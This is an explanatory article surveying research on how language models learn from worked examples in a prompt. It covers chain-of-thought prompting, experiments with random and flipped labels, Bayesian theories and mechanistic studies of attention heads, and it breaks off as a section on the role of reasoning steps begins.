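# In-context learning from a few worked examples: what language models extract and how reasoning steps affect transfer

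## What a worked example in a prompt is

In-context learning means doing a task better because of material in the prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed. The material is usually a few solved problems placed before the one the model has to solve. A large language model that gets a question wrong without these examples will often get it right with them, and on multi-step questions the improvement can be several times larger if the examples show the working. Researchers have known this since the early 2020s, but they have found it much harder to establish what the model gets from the examples.

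### Tokens, weights and prompts

A language model operates on tokens, which are chunks of text. A common word may be a single token, while a rare word may be split into several. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

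The numbers inside the model that fix those probabilities are its weights. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model behind much of the early research, has 175 billion of them. During training the developer feeds in text (300 billion tokens of it for GPT-3, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021)) and keeps nudging the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Then the nudging stops. In symbols, the trained model computes

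> p_θ(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

where θ stands for the weights and the t's are the tokens so far. A prompt supplies t's. It cannot touch θ.

"Learning" is a slightly odd word for this, because the model is exactly as it was before once the examples are removed from the prompt. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on examples of the new task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, and this changes the weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) deliberately left out fine-tuning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, to see how well the model could do with the prompt alone.

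In 2020, Brown and colleagues set the terms that are still in use. Zero-shot prompting gives the model no solved problems, though it can include an instruction in plain words. One-shot prompting gives it one, and few-shot prompting gives it several. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100, as many as would fit in GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens.

### Pairs and triples

A demonstration is a solved problem that stands in the prompt before the new one. It comes in two forms, and most of the research on this subject turns on the difference between them. Write x for a question and y for its answer. An answer-only example is the pair (x, y), with nothing in between, and a few-shot prompt built from k of them looks like this:

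> (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₖ, yₖ), x_new

A worked example puts written steps between the question and the answer, which makes it a triple:

> (x₁, steps₁, y₁), (x₂, steps₂, y₂), …, (xₖ, stepsₖ, yₖ), x_new

Both prompts end with an unanswered question. A model is likely to continue a run of pairs with an answer, and a run of triples with another set of steps followed by an answer. The reasoning text that a model writes before its answer is called a "chain of thought", and answering without it is called direct answering.

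This matters because of the loop described above. Under direct answering, the model has to produce y from the demonstrations and x_new alone. With a chain of thought, it first produces some steps, those steps join the sequence, and the model then computes y from a context that includes its own working:

> direct answering: p_θ(y | demonstrations, x_new)
>
> chain of thought: p_θ(steps | demonstrations, x_new), then p_θ(y | demonstrations, x_new, steps)

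Swapping pairs for triples therefore changes two things. The prompt contains more information about how to solve the problem, and the model writes more before it answers. Either change could explain a better score.

A small example makes all this concrete:

> 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+5=?

The prompt is a variant of a task that Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) call off-by-one addition in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*. Their version ends in 3+3. The intended rule has two stages, taking the ordinary sum and then adding one, which gives 9 where plain arithmetic gives 8. The prompt contains two answer-only examples and never states the rule, so a solver has to notice that 3 is one more than 1+1 and that 5 is one more than 2+2.

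With worked examples the same prompt becomes:

> 1+1: 1+1=2, then 2+1=3. 2+2: 2+2=4, then 4+1=5. 3+5: ?

The example now shows the previously hidden middle value and the extra 1. A model that continues in the same form will write 3+5=8, then 8+1=9.

The task is useful because its example sums are false. If the examples were 1+1=2 and 2+2=4, testers couldn't tell whether a model that answered 8 had used them, since practically any modern model can add 3 and 5 without examples. Here the examples suggest 9 while nearly all the training text suggests 8, so the output gives some indication of which had more influence.

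### From GPT-3 to "Let's think step by step"

How much few-shot examples helped GPT-3 depended heavily on the task. On TriviaQA, where the model had to answer trivia questions from memory, Brown and colleagues measured 64.3% accuracy with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. A much larger gain seems unlikely, because an example about one piece of trivia does not contain the answer to another. When the task was to recover a word that had random punctuation inserted between its letters, accuracy rose from 8.3% to 45.4% to 67.2% in the same three settings. When the task was to restore a word spelled backwards, GPT-3 stayed below 1% even with 100 examples in the prompt.

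Arithmetic fell somewhere in the middle. With examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit ones, roughly a quarter of four-digit ones and a tenth or less of five-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit addition problems and found only 17 out of 2,000, so the model probably hadn't memorised the answers. Its mistakes were often slips such as failing to carry the one. The examples gave answers without working, so the model had to do the whole sum before writing the first digit of the answer.

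A model has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation before each token, however hard the question is. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) thought this was a good part of why models struggle with multi-step calculations. They had the model write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. For 29+57, the scratchpad records that 9+7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2+5+1 gives 8 with nothing to carry, and the model then writes 86.

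Most of that work used fine-tuning to teach the format, but some of it used prompts alone. With four examples of how to evaluate a polynomial, a model of 137 billion weights got 8.8% of new ones right by answering directly and 20.1% with the scratchpad. With three examples in the prompt, the scratchpad also improved the same model's accuracy at predicting the output of short Python programs, from 11% to 26.5%. The model kept labelling its final value `v0`, but the original scoring required a variable called `output`, so it scored roughly zero until Nye and colleagues changed the criterion to accept `v0`. This shows that a model can get the calculation right from a few examples and still miss part of the format.

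A few months later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) made worked examples famous with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They did no training. They wrote eight worked examples by hand, in ordinary English, and put them in front of problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems that take several steps each. The paper's opening illustration uses a separate example, about a man with five tennis balls who buys two cans of three. The answer-only version gives just 11, while the worked version shows that two cans of three make six balls and that 5+6=11. The next question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 after the answer-only example. After the worked one, it writes out the subtraction and the addition and gets 9.

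On the full GSM8K benchmark, the largest version of Google's PaLM model (540 billion weights) scored 17.9% with answer-only examples and 56.9% with worked examples. GPT-3's score rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. PaLM's score with eight handwritten worked examples slightly exceeded the previous best of 55%, which came from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task and a second model that checked its solutions.

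The steps did not always help. On the easiest one-step problems, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without them. Small models often got worse. A GPT-3 relative with 6.7 billion weights dropped from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K, and Wei and colleagues noticed that such models tended to write fluent steps that made no sense. They estimated that worked examples start to help at around 100 billion weights, although in their own table the 62-billion version of PaLM tripled its score, from 9.6% to 29.9%. Whether the examples helped probably depended on the model family as much as on size. Wei and colleagues also tested several altered versions of the steps to find out why the steps help.

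The examples later turned out to be surprisingly, though not entirely, optional. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used a prompt with no demonstrations. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model continue. They then ran the model again on the question plus its own reasoning, with a closing phrase that asked for the final answer. They also ran few-shot prompts on the same model, a later GPT-3 variant called text-davinci-002, using the same eight examples as Wei and colleagues, which makes the comparison unusually clean. MultiArith is another set of multi-step word problems, easier than GSM8K.

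| Prompt, as run by Kojima and colleagues | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, direct answering | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight answer-only examples | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight worked examples | 93.0% | 48.7% |

On GSM8K, one generic sentence that got the model to write out its reasoning raised accuracy by 30 percentage points, and using eight carefully written worked examples raised it by another 8. Two worked examples gave 41.3%, barely more than the sentence with no examples. Increasing the number of answer-only examples from two to eight left accuracy at 15.6%. So the model could already do most of what the worked examples achieved on this benchmark, once prompted to reason in writing. The worked examples helped more on MultiArith, where accuracy was 14 points higher with them than with the sentence. On CommonsenseQA,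 a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

If a model can reason at length but needs prompting to do so, further training can make it reason that way by default. A reasoning model has been trained further, usually with reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gave a widely read account of the method. Its experimental model, R1-Zero, earned reward only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. It had no human-written reasoning to copy. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

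In commercial products, the reasoning is often hidden. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from the GPT-5.5 period, describes models generating from a few hundred to tens of thousands of "reasoning tokens" before the visible reply. Developers can adjust the amount of reasoning and, on some models, set it to "none", which amounts to direct answering. These models need no demonstration to start reasoning, so OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* tells developers to try a prompt without examples first.

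### What a correct answer leaves open

A model could answer 9 to the 3+5 question for different reasons. Its training text may have contained puzzles of this sort, and the examples prompted it to recall them. It may be imitating the layout of the worked version, where every line ends by adding 1, a pattern a model can reproduce without learning a rule. Or it may have learned a rule from the prompt that it did not have before and could apply elsewhere.

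Brown and colleagues chose their terms to avoid taking a position on whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from a prompt or recognises ones it learned in training. They suspected that the answer varies by task. They thought the ability to translate must come from training, though possibly from text organised very differently from the test problems. Using an invented word after reading its definition looks more like learning something new.

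A controlled change to the examples can help show what a model took from them, which a higher score on more problems of the same kind would not. For instance, a researcher could replace them with 1+1=4 and 2+2=6 and check whether the model's answer to 3+5 changes to 10. Ye and colleagues built one such control into their test set by leaving out any problem whose answer already appeared in the examples, so that a model could not score by copying it. The other option is to test for transfer, meaning success on problems that differ from the examples in a stated way, such as longer numbers, unfamiliar content or a different structure. A model that had only copied the layout of two single-digit sums should start to fail as the problems become less like the examples, and researchers can learn a good deal about what it took from the examples by seeing where it fails.

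## Recognising a familiar task versus learning a new one

Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples in a prompt teach a model something new or only indicate which of its existing skills to use. From 2022 onwards, researchers tried to distinguish the two by changing the answers in the examples and keeping everything else the same. Nearly all of this work uses examples without reasoning steps and has the model answer directly.

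### What each idea predicts

Film reviews are a common test case. A prompt might contain a dozen reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new, unlabelled review. Task recognition means using the examples to identify a task the model could already do. The training data of a model trained on much of the web includes many reviews with verdicts attached, so the reviews and the two labels may be enough for it to identify the task. Task learning means using the examples to learn a new input-output rule, so it matters which label goes with which review.

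Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned the difference into an equation. A model that only recognises tasks satisfies

> p_θ(y | x_new, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) = p_θ(y | x_new, {x₁, …, xₖ}, {y₁, …, yₖ})

The left side of the equation contains the question-answer pairs, while the right side lists the questions and answers separately, without indicating which answer belongs to which question. If the two sides are equal, shuffling the answers among the questions does not change the prediction.

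Off-by-one addition, in which every answer is one too high, illustrates the difference. A model that only recognises familiar tasks would respond the same way to "1+1=3, 2+2=5" and "1+1=5, 2+2=3", since both prompts contain the same sums and the same answers. A model that answers 9 to 3+5 after the first prompt but not after the second must have used which answer was paired with which sum.

The table below gives predictions for the three standard ways of altering labels in a two-way task such as classifying film reviews. Testers score the model's answer against the new review's true label, except in the last row, where they score it against the symbol that stands for that label.

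| Labels in the examples | A model that only recognises | A model that only learns from the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls to guessing, as there is no rule to learn |
| Flipped, so that good reviews are "negative" | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls far below 50% |
| Arbitrary symbols, such as "foo" and "bar" | Accuracy falls to guessing, as neither symbol has a known meaning | Accuracy hardly changes |

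### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had already proposed a theory of how ordinary next-token training could produce recognition. Documents tend to stay on one subject and follow a pattern. An encyclopaedia biography, for example, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model predicts the later words better if it infers from the earlier ones that the text is a biography. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its concept. In their theory, a model given a prompt with Einstein's nationality, then Gandhi's, then only Marie Curie's name makes the same kind of inference and predicts "Polish".

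In their account, the model's prediction is an average over all the tasks the prompt might be an instance of, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

> p(answer | prompt) = Σ_task p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

(Xie and colleagues write an integral, since concepts can vary continuously.) Some invented numbers show how quickly the average can tip. Suppose there are only two candidate tasks, ordinary addition and shifted addition, which adds one to every sum. Shifted addition is rare in text, so put the odds before any examples at 1 to 999. An example like 1+1=3 has a probability of 90% under shifted addition and, because people make slips, 1% under ordinary addition. Each such example is therefore 90 times likelier under shifted addition, and it multiplies the odds by 90:

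> odds after k examples = (1/999) × 90ᵏ

After one example the odds in favour of shifted addition are 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11, so the better answer to 3+5 is still 8. After two they are 8,100 to 999, or about 8 to 1, which gives shifted addition a probability of 89%. The probability that the answer is 9 is then 0.89 × 0.90 from shifted addition plus 0.11 × 0.01 from ordinary addition, or about 80%. A third example would raise the odds to around 730 to 1. The examples only change the balance between two rules the model had from the start, though from the outside it looks as if the model suddenly learned a rule.

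Xie and colleagues proved a general version. As the number of examples n grows, the influence of a wrong task relative to the right one shrinks like exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example and must be negative. In the toy case, r for ordinary addition is ln(1/90), about −4.5. The proof is difficult because prompts differ from ordinary documents. Biographies, for example, hardly ever jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues showed that the inference still works if each example provides more information about the task than is lost at the unnatural transitions between examples. They also found that longer examples help even when the tasks are hard to tell apart, so the inputs are informative as well as their pairing with outputs. When they trained small networks on artificial documents with known concepts, in-context learning appeared both in transformers,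 the kind of network behind today's language models, and in LSTMs, an older design.

The proof assumes that the prompt's task belongs to the family of concepts behind the training documents. If shifted addition starts with a probability of zero, multiplying by 90 any number of times leaves it at zero. A strict reading of the theory therefore covers recognition and rules out learning anything truly new. But the family could be very broad. If it includes "do a familiar task, then shift the answer", a model can select shifted addition without ever having seen it. The theory then allows for novel tasks but leaves open what is in the family.

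Large language models do not seem to behave exactly like Bayesian learners. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on getting expert knowledge out of language models, describes a study in which the models violated the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner has when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, the property means that a learner's forecasts do not drift on average as it conditions on outcomes drawn from its own predictions.

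### Experiments with wrong labels

The first large random-label study strongly supported recognition over learning. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models of 774 million to 175 billion weights. They ran each in two ways, predicting the label from the text or the text from the label, and counted these as 12 models. The tests covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, generally with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

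Models usually did better with examples whose labels were all wrong than with no examples. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice questions when every label was wrong, but it lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Other changes reduced accuracy more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere, accuracy dropped by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When they replaced the label words with random English words, models that predicted the label from the text lost 5 to 16 points. Breaking up the question-and-answer format made models perform about as poorly as they did with no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels. They allowed that adapting to the format,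 the kind of text and the set of possible labels might count as learning in a looser sense.

A reply appeared within months. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), by Yoo, Kim and colleagues, objected that the averages had hidden big differences between datasets. They corrupted the labels by degrees and fitted a line,

> accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of correct labels)

The slope β₁ is the number of accuracy points a model loses for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. It averaged 0.309 across 17 classification datasets in the main set-up, which would mean a gap of about 31 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. On individual datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The highest value was for a hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by up to 80 points between the two extremes.

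The most important point in the reply seems to be that the datasets with slopes under 0.1 tended to be ones where the models did badly even with correct labels. Random labels can't reduce accuracy much on a task the model already can't do, so including such tasks makes labels look unimportant. The slope was also lower when models predicted the text from the label than when they predicted the label from the text.

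Random labels are a fairly blunt test because they give a model no alternative rule to follow. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels instead, using several model families and 16 examples of each class. Small models mostly ignored the flip. But the accuracy of text-davinci-002, the later GPT-3 variant that Kojima and colleagues used, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when every label was flipped. A model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would have fallen to 9.7%, so text-davinci-002 mostly followed them, which a model that could only recognise familiar tasks couldn't have done.

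The original GPT-3 models, including the largest, scored no lower than chance. The examples in their prompts were apparently enough to cancel the old association between a good review and the word "positive", but not to replace it with the opposite one.

Jerry Wei and colleagues also tried "foo" and "bar" as labels. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, and some tasks required very large models. On a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored close to chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion.

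Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made the models better at learning arbitrary labels but also more likely to keep the ordinary meaning of familiar ones. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the tuned 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat the untuned one by 9.6 points. With flipped labels, no tuned version scored below chance, while the untuned PaLM scored as low as 31%. The second effect may depend on the kind of tuning, since text-davinci-002 also came from an instruction-tuned family and readily followed the flipped labels.

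Pan and colleagues then ran correct labels, random labels and arbitrary symbols side by side on 16 classification datasets, with three model families and up to 32 examples. They drew a new assignment of symbols for every prompt, because even the digit 0 turned out to lean towards "negative". The two abilities behaved differently as the models grew:

- With random labels, accuracy was roughly flat. The smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, was already about 10 points above guessing after eight examples, and neither more examples nor a bigger model improved matters much.
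- With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly however many examples they had. Large models improved steadily, and with 16 examples the 175-billion GPT-3 and the 66-billion OPT, an open model from Meta, did as well as they had with correct labels.

GPT-3 could adopt meaningless labels even though it could not adopt flipped ones, presumably because a new label is easier to learn when it has no old meaning that conflicts with the new one.

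These results did not explain why Min and colleagues had seen so little effect. One reason may be that their models were mostly small. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, argued that accuracy was also the wrong thing to measure, because a model's confidence in the right label can fall from 95% to 60% without changing its answer. They measured the probabilities instead and tested every number of examples that would fit in the prompt. On tasks the model could do, random labels almost always lowered the probability of the correct answer compared with correct labels, and the gap widened as examples were added. The largest model they tried, LLaMa-2 with 70 billion weights, did worse with random labels on all nine datasets.

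The paper also includes a task that no model could have seen in training, which was to identify who wrote each of a set of private messages between two of its authors. LLaMa-2 models did significantly better than guessing from examples alone. This is better evidence of task learning than the "foo" and "bar" result, because a model can already know what authorship is but not how these two people write.

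When the examples contradicted what a model had learned in training, its performance improved at first but levelled off before it fully followed the new rule. Kossen and colleagues found no extra instruction that fixed this. Models also gave more weight to examples near the end of the prompt. The Bayesian account can't explain this if the examples are independent draws from one task, because swapping two of them doesn't change the product of their likelihoods.

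### Small networks trained from scratch

It's hard to be sure what a large language model has seen. An alternative is to train a small network from scratch, so that the experimenter knows every task in its training data. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, did this with a 9.5-million-weight transformer that never saw a word of text. Each training prompt used a fresh linear function

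> f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

with 20 hidden coefficients w drawn at random. The prompt listed some inputs with their outputs, and the network had to predict the output for a new input.

The function has 20 unknowns and each example supplies one equation, so least squares, the standard statistical method for this problem, finds the function exactly after 20 examples. The trained transformer had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1.

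The network was too accurate to have relied on recalling coefficients from training. It was trained on 32 million sets of coefficients, and Garg and colleagues calculated that using the best match would leave an error of around 0.2. When they trained another network on only 10,000 different sets, the best match would have left an error of 0.5, yet this network performed about as well as the first. Similar networks also learned to infer small decision trees and simple neural networks from examples.

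These networks clearly learn tasks in the sense that matters here, because the rule for a given prompt is not in the weights. But they were trained only on this kind of exercise. The first network was trained only on linear functions, so it would be odd to say that it learned about linearity from the prompt. It already had a family of rules and a procedure for choosing among them, and the examples supplied the 20 numbers. Language models develop in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text, so it's unclear how far the comparison applies to them.

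In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a task family a network must see in training to handle the rest. They used linear functions with ten coefficients and treated each set of coefficients as an arrow of length one. They trained each network only on arrows within a set angle of a fixed direction, then tested it on the rest. Networks trained on angles of up to about 120 degrees worked well inside their training region and badly outside it. Above 120 degrees, the networks did about equally well everywhere, including on arrows pointing almost directly away from the centre of the training region. With noise in the examples, this change came at around 135 degrees.

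A 120-degree cap covers three quarters of an ordinary sphere and roughly 94% of the surface in ten dimensions, so the networks still needed training tasks from most of the sphere before they could handle the rest. But they did switch abruptly between the two behaviours, and the switch stayed at about the same angle when Goddard and colleagues changed the number of dimensions or the depth of the network.

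The number of distinct tasks also mattered. Among 480 networks, each trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, those trained on too few fitted their training tasks but failed on new ones, even from the same region. Networks trained on more tasks handled new ones from that region, and those trained on enough tasks spread over a wide enough angle handled new tasks from anywhere on the sphere.

Given only a few examples, the networks trained on narrow regions were more accurate than least squares inside those regions, because their training had already narrowed down the likely answers. A model that recognises tasks has this advantage over one that learns them from the examples whenever the task is familiar.

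The comparison with Bayes poses a problem for the view that in-context learning is ideal inference. An ideal Bayesian trained on a limited region gives every arrow outside it a probability of zero, so its best estimate of such an arrow is the closest one on the region's edge. Networks trained on angles of 45 degrees or more did better than this on the far side of the sphere. They could do so only because they had not become ideal Bayesians with respect to their training data. Goddard and colleagues leave open what starting beliefs, if any, would make the networks' behaviour Bayesian.

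### Induction heads and function vectors

All the experiments so far judge a model by its output, but researchers can also study its internal computations. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each position in the text and updates each list layer by layer. An attention head is a small component within a layer that reads from earlier positions and adds the result to the list at the current position. Models have hundreds or thousands of heads, and researchers can describe what a few of them do.

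Induction heads are the best known. Olsson and colleagues described them in 2022 as the mechanism behind a simple kind of copying: if A was followed by B earlier in the text, then after another A the model predicts B. Ye and colleagues illustrate it with a text about an imaginary model named "Llama 0", which requires two heads to work in sequence:

1. When the text first reaches "0", a head that looks one position back adds the information that "Llama" came just before.
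2. When "Llama" appears again later, the induction head searches for a position marked as coming after "Llama", finds "0", and makes "0" more probable as the next token.

This works even if the pair "Llama 0" never occurred in training, so it is a small case of learning from the prompt. But the head can only repeat a token already in the prompt, so it would not help with 3+5 unless a 9 had appeared in the right place.

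Function vectors look more like recognition than learning. Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) found that a model condenses the examples in a prompt into a single vector that represents the task. To build one, Todd and colleagues ran many prompts for the same task, averaged the output of each of the most influential attention heads at the last token, and summed the averages. Inserting such a vector into the model's activations on another prompt makes the model perform the same task. If the examples pair countries with their capitals and the prompt ends with Australia, the vector represents the task of naming a capital but doesn't contain the answer. It seems to work more like a pointer to something the model can already do, as we would expect if the model were recognising a familiar task.

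### Where the extra one comes from

Neither copying nor a pointer to a known task seems sufficient for off-by-one addition. Ye and colleagues tested six open models of 7 to 14 billion weights on it, using numbers up to 999. All six could do the task to some extent and improved with more examples, and two of them, Llama-3 and Phi-4, were close to perfect with eight.

Ye and colleagues did most of their analysis on Google's Gemma-2, which has 42 layers of 16 attention heads, using single-digit sums. Their method, path patching, needs two nearly identical prompts. The ordinary prompt has true sums, such as 1+1=2 and 2+2=4, followed by 3+3. The altered prompt has 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by the same question. They ran the model on both and stored the activations. Then they reran the altered prompt, replacing one head's output with its output from the ordinary prompt and passing the change along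 a chosen path through the network. If the answer moved from 7 back towards 6, that head had been carrying part of the "+1".

They scored each replacement by how far it moved the model's preference between the two answers:

> r = (D_patched − D_altered) / (D_altered − D_ordinary)

Here D is the model's raw score for 6 minus its raw score for 7. An r of 0% means that the replacement had no effect, and −100% means that the model had gone fully back to ordinary addition. The strongest single head, number 7 in layer 39, scored −27%. After tracing the paths backwards from the output, Ye and colleagues arrived at 18 heads in three groups:

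1. The model appears to do ordinary addition first. At the equals sign in "1+1=", it drafts a 2, but the next token is 3. Eight "previous token" heads, which look back from the 3 to the equals sign, record the discrepancy at the position of the 3.
2. At the final equals sign, after "3+3", six "function induction" heads read from the answers in the earlier examples, where the discrepancy is on record, and write "+1" into the current position.
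3. Four "consolidation" heads in the last two layers seem to combine everything into the final answer.

This is the layout of an induction head, with a small function in place of the copied token.

The most direct test disabled the six function induction heads by replacing their outputs with those from the ordinary prompt. With 16 examples, the intact model got 86% of off-by-one problems right. With the heads disabled, it got none right and gave the ordinary sum every time, so it could still add but no longer applied the off-by-one step. Disabling six randomly chosen heads had little effect.

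Ye and colleagues then tested what each head contributes on its own. They took a trivial prompt of the form 2=2, 3=?, where the model would normally answer 3, and added a head's stored output to the activations at the last equals sign. One head raised the probability of the input plus one, and another raised the probabilities of all digits larger than the input. A third lowered the probability of the input itself, and a fourth lowered that of the input minus one. None of them reliably added one on its own, but the summed outputs of nine heads (the original six plus three weaker ones) came very close. When the examples shifted the sums by two, or downwards, the heads' outputs changed to match.

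The same machinery turned out to serve other tasks that combine a familiar step with an unexpected shift:

| Task | Ordinary version | Version in the altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Off-by-two addition | 4+3=7 | 4+3=9 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Correct choice is B | Answer given as C |
| Caesar cipher | c becomes c | c becomes e |
| Base-8 addition | 25+16=41 | 25+16=43 |

Disabling the same six heads substantially reduced the model's accuracy on the altered versions of all four tasks and made it revert more often to the ordinary answers. The model kept some ability on the altered multiple-choice and cipher tasks, so other heads must contribute to those.

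In base-8 addition, Gemma-2 could pick up "add 2" from examples but struggled with "add 2 if there is a carry". The correct answer is the ordinary base-10 sum plus 2 when a column carries, and the same as that sum when it doesn't. On problems that needed the extra 2, Gemma-2 failed to add it correctly more than 80% of the time. Always adding 2 can fit many of the examples even though it is the wrong rule.

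There are some reasons for caution. Ye and colleagues identified the heads using prompts with four examples, on which Gemma-2 was right only 33% of the time. The 18 heads recover about 78% of the effect in the full model, and adding six more raises this to 89%. The study covers only attention heads, leaving out the other half of each layer, which probably helps with the arithmetic. Gemma-2 was also more accurate when the correct answer already appeared in the examples, so copying helps somewhat outside the controlled tests. Still, the same three groups of heads appeared in two versions of Llama and, less clearly, in Mistral, and the result of disabling the heads is hard to explain unless they carry the shift.

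The result also helps explain how models handle flipped labels. Halawi and colleagues found in 2023 that models given false labels tend to reach the true answer in their early layers and replace it in later ones. Ye and colleagues see the same two steps in flipped labels and off-by-one addition, where the model does the familiar task and then applies a change inferred from the examples. For flipped film reviews the change is a swap of two words, and for off-by-one addition it is a small arithmetic step. This suggests that small models ignore flipped labels because they can do the familiar task but have not developed much of the machinery for applying the change.

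### Information the model had but did not use

Sometimes an example may instead get the model to use information it has already extracted from the prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested this with hidden maps, such as a four-by-four grid with a different fruit on each square. The model sees the grid only as a random walk, written as a list of 48 to 80 fruits in which each fruit is next to the previous one on the grid. The prompt then gives a few pairs, such as lime and fig, that illustrate a move two squares to the right, and ends with a fruit from which the model has to make the same move.

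Lepori and colleagues had already shown that models are bad at this even when their activations contain the map. Matsutani and colleagues placed up to 32 demonstrations before the problem. Each was a solved case with its own walk, pairs and answer. The fruits were in new places each time, so copying the answers would not help. Accuracy rose for all three Qwen3 models they studied most closely and on all five shapes of map. Demonstrations on a map of a different shape also helped.

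The model already had the map before it saw any demonstrations. Matsutani and colleagues showed this by training a probe, a simple formula that reads the activations and places each fruit at a point on a plane so that neighbours end up close together. The probe could recover which fruits were neighbours about as well with no demonstrations as with 32.

The demonstrations did change where in the activations the map was stored. A probe trained on activations from prompts with demonstrations failed on activations from prompts without them, even though the walk in the question was identical. To test whether the model was using the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased the part of the activations that held it. As a control, they erased an unrelated part of the same size. Erasing the map did more damage than the control, and the extra damage was greater when the prompt contained demonstrations.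 In the middle and later layers, the model's attention also shifted away from the pairs and towards the walk.

The demonstrations moved the map without changing its quality, and made the model's answer depend on it more. Matsutani and colleagues say that this accounts for only part of the improvement. Some of it comes from shortcuts, such as ruling out candidates. Their detailed analysis also covers only fairly small models, with 4 to 14 billion weights. But it raises the possibility that demonstrations help a model use a map it already has. The label experiments could not have revealed this, because a film review contains no hidden map.

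### Separate processes or ends of a range

There is decent evidence that recognising a familiar task and learning a new one are separate abilities. They respond differently to model size and to the number of examples, and they can interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both abilities during training and found that they competed, and that in-context learning was worse where the competition was stronger. By combining two small models in a way that drew on both abilities, they outperformed a model with more than twice as many weights. The location of the attention heads involved is some further evidence of separation. In Llama-2, the heads that carry function vectors sit before layer 20, while the function induction heads sit in layers 29 to 31. However, Ye and colleagues think the later heads may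 be a special case of the same general mechanism as the earlier ones, used when a task has a second step.

Recognition and learning are hard to separate sharply because every case of task learning seems to involve a good deal of recognition. Pan and colleagues concede that a model in their experiment that learns to write 0 for bad reviews may be linking the symbol to an idea of sentiment it already had, which they say could count as an advanced form of recognition. Tasks also differ in how much information the examples must supply. In the review task it is a single bit, namely which symbol is which, while in the private-message task it is the habits of two writers, and in the experiment of Garg and colleagues it is 20 numbers. Off-by-one addition needs comparatively little, because the model can already add and count up by one, and only has to find out from the prompt that it should do both.

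Recognising a familiar task and learning a new one therefore seem better understood as two ends of a range, defined by how much of the rule the examples have to provide, with somewhat different mechanisms along it. A model can be near the recognition end on one task and far from it on another, and larger models can generally go further towards the learning end. The evidence is weakest at that end, where a language model would learn a rule that it could not assemble from a few familiar pieces, and none of the language-model experiments here shows this happening.

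## What the written steps in an example contribute

Most of the experiments on recognition and learning used answer-only examples, which contain very little information about how to reach an answer. Worked examples also include the method, and in 2022 they tripled PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K. When researchers damaged the steps in various ways, accuracy often fell much less than it would have if the model had been following the written method.

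### Four things the steps could supply

The worked version of off-by-one addition is written as "1+1=2, then 2+1=3". These steps could help a model answer 3+5 in four ways, and a different change to the prompt tests for each.

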